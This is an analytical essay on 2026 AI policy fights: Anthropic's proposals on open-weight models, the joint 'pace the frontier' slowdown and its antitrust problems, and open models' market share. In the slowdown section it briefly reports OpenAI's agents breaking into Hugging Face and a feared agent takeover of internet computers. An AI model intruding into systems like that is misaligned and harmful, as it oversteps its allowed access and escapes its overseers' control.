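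A company privately seeking a ban would have been foolish to sign the letter, since opponents could quote it against the company. The public record now contradicts the claim that Google and OpenAI wanted open models banned, though signing the letter does not show that a company likes open competition.

### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic published a reply by Amodei on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, perhaps with a model it kept secret. His second was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves might behave dangerously.

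He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither. The Chinese government could still use its own models, and criminals are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

Amodei instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against "industrial-scale distillation", and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but not that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

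Amodei's denial is consistent with everything he is known to have said since 2023. His critics argue more convincingly that his three measures together would have much of the effect of a ban. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), summarised Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while seeking to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. He argued that if tests can find a dangerous ability regardless of how a model acquired it, action against distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hinders cheaper competitors. He also thought that mandatory testing could become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies could manage.

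Eric Miller, a technology adviser, had made a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He wrote it three days before Amodei's reply, so he was attacking the June essay and the 2023 testimony. Miller thought only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person start-up could not comply. He also quoted the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who jokingly summarized Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

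### Chip controls

Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. These restrictions would affect every Chinese developer that needs such chips, including start-ups and universities, whether or not it publishes its weights. They would not affect open developers in America or Europe, or models that people had already downloaded.

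Even so, chip controls could reduce the supply of good open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". If Chinese developers had fewer chips, Americans would probably have weaker free models, and Anthropic would have fewer cheap competitors.

But Anthropic's demand predates Kimi K3. Amodei's first recommendation to the Senate in July 2023 was to secure the supply of AI chips, and he said he worried about American products ending up in the wrong places. At the same hearing, Russell said that Chinese laboratories were mostly building copies not nearly as good as American systems. Those laboratories were hardly a commercial threat to Anthropic then. Masnick, who dislikes the policy, agrees that it is older than this dispute and is not aimed at a business model.

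Miller argues that the controls don't work. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022, he wrote, Beijing spent billions of dollars on its own chip industry and created a fiercer competitor. If he is right, the policy fails by Amodei's own standards, though it would also be a poor way to protect Anthropic.

### Distillation

Anthropic's demand for action on distillation is the hardest to separate from its commercial interest. Amodei argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly escape the chip controls and come within months of the American frontier. It also lets them sell a cheaper substitute for Claude, made partly with Claude's answers.

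Masnick is wrong that testing makes this measure redundant. Pre-release tests might catch a model that helps criminals, but Amodei's greater worry was a Chinese government with better AI, which American tests would do nothing to prevent. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the sounder criticism that Amodei's argument about the danger of powerful AI in the wrong state's hands may support good American policy, but "it is not a safety argument".

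The measure's reach among open developers depends on the meaning of "industrial-scale", the only limit Amodei gave. It would presumably cover a company that uses thousands of false accounts to collect millions of answers, but not the university team that built Vicuna in 2023 from conversations posted online. Many developers who use a closed model's answers to improve or check their own models fall between these two cases. Axios reported that supporters of open models feared that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on independently built models.

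That fear is reasonable because distillation can be hard to prove. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Several people told Masnick they did not see how this was possible, since Anthropic had released Fable only in June and then had to withdraw it for nearly three weeks. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, but that would be a different accusation. If the government punished a company on a mistaken suspicion, it would also hurt the company's American users.

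The law is also unclear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought breach of contract was usually a stronger claim against distillation than copyright infringement or theft of trade secrets, because customers accept a company's terms of service. Those terms do not bind someone who only downloads the resulting model. Critics add that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but the government could still have good reasons to stop large-scale distillation.

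In October 2026, Anthropic limited access to its models' reasoning, introduced a system for detecting bulk copying, and began charging for some malicious requests. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says the company reported that these measures cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. This weakens the case for government action because it shows that a company can do a lot without a new law, although Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other companies took similar measures.

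### Mandatory testing

Of the three measures, only mandatory testing would apply directly to American open developers. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the June essay would require it of companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

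The October 2026 model Beam, from the American start-up Reflection AI, shows how much room this leaves. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations for each active parameter and each token, it would cross the threshold only if Reflection had trained it on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹³ tokens.

That is 72 trillion tokens, more than four times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, so Beam probably falls below the threshold. The table compares Beam with other open developers, two of which are invented.

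| Open developer | Training operations | Revenue and research spending | Must it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university with a small model | Below 10²⁵ | Below both limits | No |
| Reflection AI, with Beam | Probably below 10²⁵ | Makes no difference | Probably not |
| A start-up with a large model, $50 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending | Above 10²⁵ | Below both limits | No |
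| Meta, with a model like Llama 3.1 | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Research spending above the limit | Yes |

Miller's ten-person start-up would therefore have been exempt, and Anthropic had published the exemption a month before he wrote. But he also argued that small companies would suffer if the rules suppressed the open models they build on, and the exemption would not prevent that. A start-up that relies on a free model from Meta would lose it if Meta could not get the next version approved.

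The exemption may not last, either. Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. In his July reply, Amodei described the exemption as one for "less capable models". Under a pure capability threshold, the third developer in the table could lose its exemption.

An open model's chance of passing depends on how dangerous it is without its safeguards. An examiner has to assume that someone will remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. A weak model such as gpt-oss could pass even under that assumption. The examiner would also have to be more certain than with a closed model, because the government could not reverse a mistaken approval.

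According to a report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, an American frontier developer said in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic had sold Fable, a closed model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking, but the committees said anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

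Under Amodei's proposal, a regulator could approve Fable because of its safeguards and reject an equally capable open model because its safeguards would not last. For models that capable, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open release. A developer might avoid this by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Amodei mentioned research, some of it Anthropic's own, into training open models more safely. A regulator that considered only marginal risk might also approve the open model if a similar one was already public.

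The critics are therefore right about the strongest open models, but not about small developers. As with SB 1047, treating open models differently would reflect a real difference in danger, but it would also favour the companies that sell closed ones. Bengio proposed much the same test in 2023, so the idea is hard to call just a commercial tactic.

An American testing rule would do little to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, which is a further difficulty for the theory that it wanted testing for that purpose. The regulator could not make Moonshot submit its models, and Americans could still download whatever Moonshot published. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped that China would cooperate because it also fears biological weapons. Without China's cooperation, the rule would mostly hold back American developers such as Meta. To keep out untested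 Chinese models, the government would have to forbid American companies to use them, which is the ban Amodei called useless.

A testing requirement does not have to include a power to block releases. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access to frontier models, but they would not need government approval to release a model or have to fix any problems the government found, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A developer of open-weight models could therefore comply and still publish the weights. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, which would have required a court's agreement to block a model, was also milder than Amodei's essay.

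### What the government had done by December 2026

The government took its toughest action in these months against a closed-model company, Anthropic, which shut off Fable because of the June export controls. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33 percent, according to The Next Web. The government later lifted the controls.

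In August the White House completed a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chan concluded that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". David Sacks, who had publicly championed open weights and accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, was advising the White House and had more influence than Anthropic on this question.

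By mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open models or punished their developers for distillation by adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions. Listing might have changed little for American users, because it mainly limits what Americans can supply to a company. Hugging Face was still able to use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July, although Zhipu was already on the list.

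Congress was considering narrower restrictions. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. It would also cover software built on them, so an American start-up that adapted Kimi K3 could lose government customers. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them. Zhou expected such rules to discourage contractors from using Chinese models even in their other work.

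On 16 November the Commerce Department adopted part of what Amodei wanted on chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which controls on physical exports did not prevent. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify the end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). It also requires more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

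Four days later the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chaired the two House committees, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. They compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American telephone companies had bought despite official warnings. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told them that Alibaba's Qwen models helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company paid the Chinese developers to use the models.

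The chairmen's strongest evidence is about misuse. They cited reports that an attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn. Their evidence about business use is weaker because, as the committees accepted, running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The Korean attack also supports Amodei's argument against a ban, since stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not have stopped the attacker.

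*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, make companies disclose which models their products contain, and punish illicit distillation, as Anthropic had asked. But their first proposal was a national effort to build American open-weight models that could match the Chinese ones on price and performance. If it succeeded, OpenAI and Anthropic would face cheap competitors that no one could exclude for being Chinese.

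## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development jointly

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies improve their models more slowly, and he asked the government to let them coordinate without breaking competition law. Several of his main competitors agreed within hours. Critics who had spent three years looking for proof that the market leaders wanted to restrain competition could now cite his public request.

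### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had raised the idea in a June essay on *recursive self-improvement*, or AI that designs and builds its own successors. Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

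A copy of the list from that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Of the first day's signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Nearly half were from Anthropic, so support across the industry was less even than the total suggests. However, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed, and both work for smaller laboratories, which have little reason to help the leaders stay ahead.

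Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

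Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as an evaluator. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

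In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver from competition law for certain conversations about safety. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

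Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how to make models safe.

### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman gave the most specific answer. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators and said that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without committing his company to anything.

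Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, counts Demis Hassabis among those who publicly agreed that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier.

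The company heads agreed on the principle, and two of them agreed on the evaluators. But neither Altman nor Musk said how much his company would slow down, which is the part that would cost money. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared, also had a financial interest, since companies that train fewer large models may buy fewer chips.

### The resemblance to a cartel

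AI companies compete largely by releasing better models. If all the leading companies improve more slowly, each can sell its current model for longer and spend less on replacing it, while customers wait for better ones. An agreement of this kind would come close to the economic definition of a cartel, a word venture investors had used loosely in 2023.

Four consumers made that argument in a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

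The plaintiffs rely on public statements in which, they say, the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed an agreement. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so their case does not address the companies' motive for raising them, and sincerity would not necessarily be a defence.

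The timing made the proposal look worse because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown would most benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

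He had also changed his mind. In 2023, when OpenAI led the field and others called for a pause, he thought a pause made little sense. He said the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason, because no 2023 model could have done what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But it also means that the right time for a slowdown came after Anthropic had taken the lead.

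The share sale does not clearly support the critics. A company about to sell shares usually promises investors fast growth, but Amodei was telling them that the industry should slow down and that its products might cause a catastrophe. Investors would welcome this only if they believed every serious competitor would slow down too.

### Sacks on slowing down alone

David Sacks objected that the companies are free to slow down now. No law forces Anthropic to train a stronger model, so if Amodei really expects a disaster within a year, he can act without anyone's permission. He seems to put his market position first by making the largest sacrifice depend on his competitors.

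The reply is that the fastest company determines when dangerous models arrive. If the leader is three months ahead of the next laboratory and stops alone, the other laboratory catches up three months later and carries on. The leader has then delayed the danger by three months at most and lost its influence over what happens. Every company near the front would have to slow down to gain the year or two that Amodei wants.

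Sacks is right about those three months, though. A leading company can give up its own lead for safety without an agreement or a waiver, and how much of it Anthropic is willing to give up would be good evidence of how seriously it takes its own warning. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

### Karpf on self-policing

Dave Karpf, who writes about the public statements of technology executives, accepts, like Scott Alexander, that Amodei is sincere. But he argues that sincerity is not enough when the company has opposing interests. He noted that Amodei was worried about the danger, but "not worried enough to delay going public".

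Karpf focused on the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic paid them the roughly $400,000 a year it was advertising for entry-level jobs, he argued, they would depend on the company they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, the good ones would soon apply to work there. He thought the likely result was another Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

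Anthropic's version has one safeguard against this. The evaluators are allowed to publish what they find, which gives them some power over the company because their findings could embarrass it. But Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and evaluators who expect to lose their access may soften their reports.

Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to require the evaluators. Karpf's better point is that Amodei favours rules that require everyone to do what Anthropic already does. Such rules, like California's SB 53, would favour Anthropic over other large laboratories but not over small developers.

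### Whether the companies need an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to hold safety talks without one. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less hostile to the idea in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but agrees that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, competitors in many industries write common safety standards, and a company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned joint project. If companies can already cooperate legally, an exemption would mainly protect cooperation that courts have good reason to punish.

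Others think the antitrust risk is real. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause. His concern has a precedent. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

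Both sides are partly right because they have different agreements in mind. Two laboratories can probably exchange warnings about a dangerous behaviour, or share a method for preventing it, without an exemption. They would probably need one to agree to improve their products at half speed, and the class action shows that someone will sue them if they try.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a statute don't need an agreement with one another, and legislators would decide the pace instead of the firms that profit from it. This is the best argument against the waiver, and it does not depend on whether Amodei is honest. But Congress may act too late. Amodei feared a disaster within a year, and Congress had passed no general AI safety law in the three years since Altman's testimony.

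A US antitrust waiver would not settle the legal question abroad either. Constantin pointed out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. Since then, it has written informal protection for only one kind of standard agreed among competitors, sustainability standards.

### LeCun and the Enlightenment

Yann LeCun objected on principle, saying that slowing down is against the Enlightenment. He has similarly compared restrictions on AI to restrictions on the printing press. In his view, knowledge makes people freer and better off, so delaying it requires a very strong reason, and he does not think fear of runaway machines is one.

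Amodei accepts that delay would do real harm. He mentions in his essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will bring such cures, slowing it by a year will mean that some people die who could have been saved.

But slowing training is different from suppressing knowledge. Amodei wants to use the time for research on how models work and why they misbehave, and for public debate about how society should use them. An Enlightenment thinker might well prefer that to a race whose participants don't understand what they are building. LeCun's principle cannot show whether the danger is great enough to justify the delay, so the dispute still depends on whether the risk claim is right. The principle is a stronger objection to an agreement that a few companies negotiate in private, because the public could not examine their reasons.

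### Who would catch up

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whom the limit covers. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both normally improve at the same speed. Count progress in months of work at that normal speed, so that the gap is 6. If the leader drops to half speed and the follower moves at a fraction *f* of normal speed, the follower needs

6 ÷ (*f* − 0.5) months to catch up.

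A follower that keeps its full pace (*f* = 1) catches up after 12 months. A follower that slows to three-quarters of its pace takes 24 months, and one that slows to half never catches up.

Each row of the table uses different assumptions. In the second row, the follower learns everything by copying the leader's models six months after they appear. In the third, the limit applies to any developer whose models reach the level the leader had when the slowdown began.

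| Assumption | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Does the follower catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower is exempt and works independently | 3 | 0 | Yes, after 12 months |
| The follower copies the leader six months late | 3 | 3 | No |
| The limit binds anyone who nears the frontier | 3 | 3 | No |
| The limit binds both from the start | 6 | 6 | No |

In the first row the leader gives up its whole advantage, so a leader that wanted to protect its position would not propose that arrangement. The last row is better for the leader than it may appear, because the gap is still six months of normal work, but at half speed the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current level.

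Amodei's second step covers "frontier AI companies within democratic countries". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would be in the last row, where everyone slows down together and the order stays the same. An American or European company that is still catching up, such as Meta or Reflection AI, would be in the third row if the limit applied once it reached the frontier. It could approach the leaders but not pass them while the limit lasted. The critics have a strong case about companies like these, whatever Amodei intended.

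The limit would not cover Chinese developers until the third step succeeded. They publish most of the best open models, so the slowdown would give the leaders' cheapest open competitors time to catch up, which is the opposite of what the capture charge implies. How much the Chinese developers caught up would depend on how much they rely on copying, so their case falls somewhere between the first row and the second.

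Amodei's other policies would change this result. He wants tighter chip controls, which would lower *f*, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would make copying harder. If the two measures together held Chinese developers to half speed, the American leaders could slow down without losing their lead. His statement that the United States can pace development without losing its lead makes sense only with such restrictions, or with an agreement that China also keeps. The slowdown alone would therefore help open competitors, but it might not if combined with these restrictions.

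The calculation assumes steady progress. If better models speed up research, as Amodei believes, a leader working at full speed would pull further ahead each month, so it would give up more by accepting a limit than calculated here.

### What had come of it by December 2026

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The administration was much less sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust relief, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

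The two requests are compatible, because a company may want to act before a law passes. But antitrust law is also regulation, and it protects customers from agreements among the companies making the request.

In October the administration called the companies' bid for government help to coordinate "moat-digging", the same metaphor critics had used. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from both Congress and federal regulators, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. If that description is accurate, the companies asked for more in private than he had in public. They still had no exemption in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether this sort of cooperation needed special protection at all. The administration's response suggests that the companies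 had not captured their regulator.

President Trump instead brought technology executives to the White House on 29 September to sign an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies got the self-policing that Karpf had warned about, but not the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House in early December gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

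Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, reports that evaluators had begun working inside the company. The new essay relies more on legislation, proposing a law that would make companies assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators as Anthropic had done. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from designing its successors entirely by itself, and would pace frontier progress more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

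A legal limit on the pace of frontier development would address much of the objection to a private agreement, though the leading developers could still keep their rankings. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require such limits, but it was only a draft in December.

It is hard to tell whether any company slowed down, because outsiders can't see how fast it would have improved its models without the promise. Even a two-week halt in training would remove only about 4 percent of a year's work. The public results do not suggest a slowdown. By 1 December, OpenAI's Astra models could break into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, had failed to break into. OpenAI may have done much of the work on Astra before September, so the models of 2027 will be a better test.

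## What happened to open models in the market

Open-weight models survived the years when critics expected regulation to eliminate them. While the leading companies debated a slowdown in autumn 2026, other developers kept releasing open models only months behind the frontier. LeCun's 2023 forecast, however, was that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI if the campaign against open research succeeded, so testing it depends on whether any law restricted open weights.

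### How far open models trail

Several large open-weight models appeared in the last months of 2026. The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind when its weights were released. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the month since. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind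 in January 2025.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since then as the lag. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

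Under the stricter version, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

Epoch warns that its method may understate the lag. Closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers prepare more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

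Open models also seem to lag further behind in hacking, where a delay may matter most for safety. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's best model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its figures the gap has widened slightly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests the gap is narrowing. It uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and calculates that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.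 But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a few months of faster progress is a poor basis for such a forecast.

### How much people use them

Open models' share of the market can be 4 percent or 69 percent, depending on what one counts. The highest figures come from gateways, services that let developers use many companies' models through one account. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gives open models' share of tokens on the gateway OpenRouter, and *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) gives their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway.

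Gateway figures probably exaggerate the role of open models. They leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as everyone who uses ChatGPT. Developers may also choose a gateway because it makes switching to a cheaper model easy. But the figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own computers.

Surveys and payment records give a much lower share for businesses. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending on AI. Ramp counted how many of them paid for platforms that give access to open and Chinese models, but its figure doesn't show how much they spent.

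| Figures | What they count | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz, late August 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter, among named models | 69.1% |
| Constellation Research, April and 22 August 2026 | Tokens on Vercel's gateway | 11%, then 62% |
| Mozilla, July 2026 | Estimated real-world use | About a third |
| National Law Review, mid-2025 | Business workloads | 13% |
| Fortune, July 2026 | AI-buying businesses that paid for a platform offering open models | 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January |
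| Mozilla, July 2026 | Revenue | 4% |

The estimates of total use are rough. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but puts open models at 20 percent of use, not a third. Both agree on 4 percent of revenue. If *u* is open models' share of use and *r* their share of revenue, closed models earn

[(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *u*)] ÷ (*r* ÷ *u*)

times as much for the same amount of use. That comes to 12 times if open models have a third of the use, and 6 times if they have a fifth.

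Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use, so adoption by large American companies can have little effect on revenue. The House chairmen's report also named the maker of the coding tool Cursor as a user of Chinese models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

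### The difference in price

The typical open model is only moderately cheaper than a closed one. Tunguz compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median price among leading open models was about 15 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 percent less. In September, Mozilla put the best open model at 60 percent of the price of the best closed one.

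If closed models earn 6 to 12 times as much for the same use, people are probably choosing the cheapest open models much more often than typical ones. Companies that run an open model themselves may also pay its developer nothing.

Open models can become more expensive too. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first increase of its kind. But once a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, other companies can offer the same model for less. This limits how much the developer can charge, and is the main way open release protects customers from a monopoly.

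### Concentration among closed developers

A few companies receive most of what businesses spend on AI. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half in 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, behind Anthropic with 32 percent and ahead of Google with 20 percent. Menlo later put Anthropic at 40 percent of spending, OpenAI at 27 percent and Google at 21 percent, a total of 88 percent, according to the blog kcalhoon.

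On the concentration index used earlier for European privacy law, these shares give

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

before counting anyone else. That is above 2,500, the old American mark for a highly concentrated market. But OpenAI's half of the market in 2023 was enough by itself to reach 2,500, so business spending was already highly concentrated when the dispute began.

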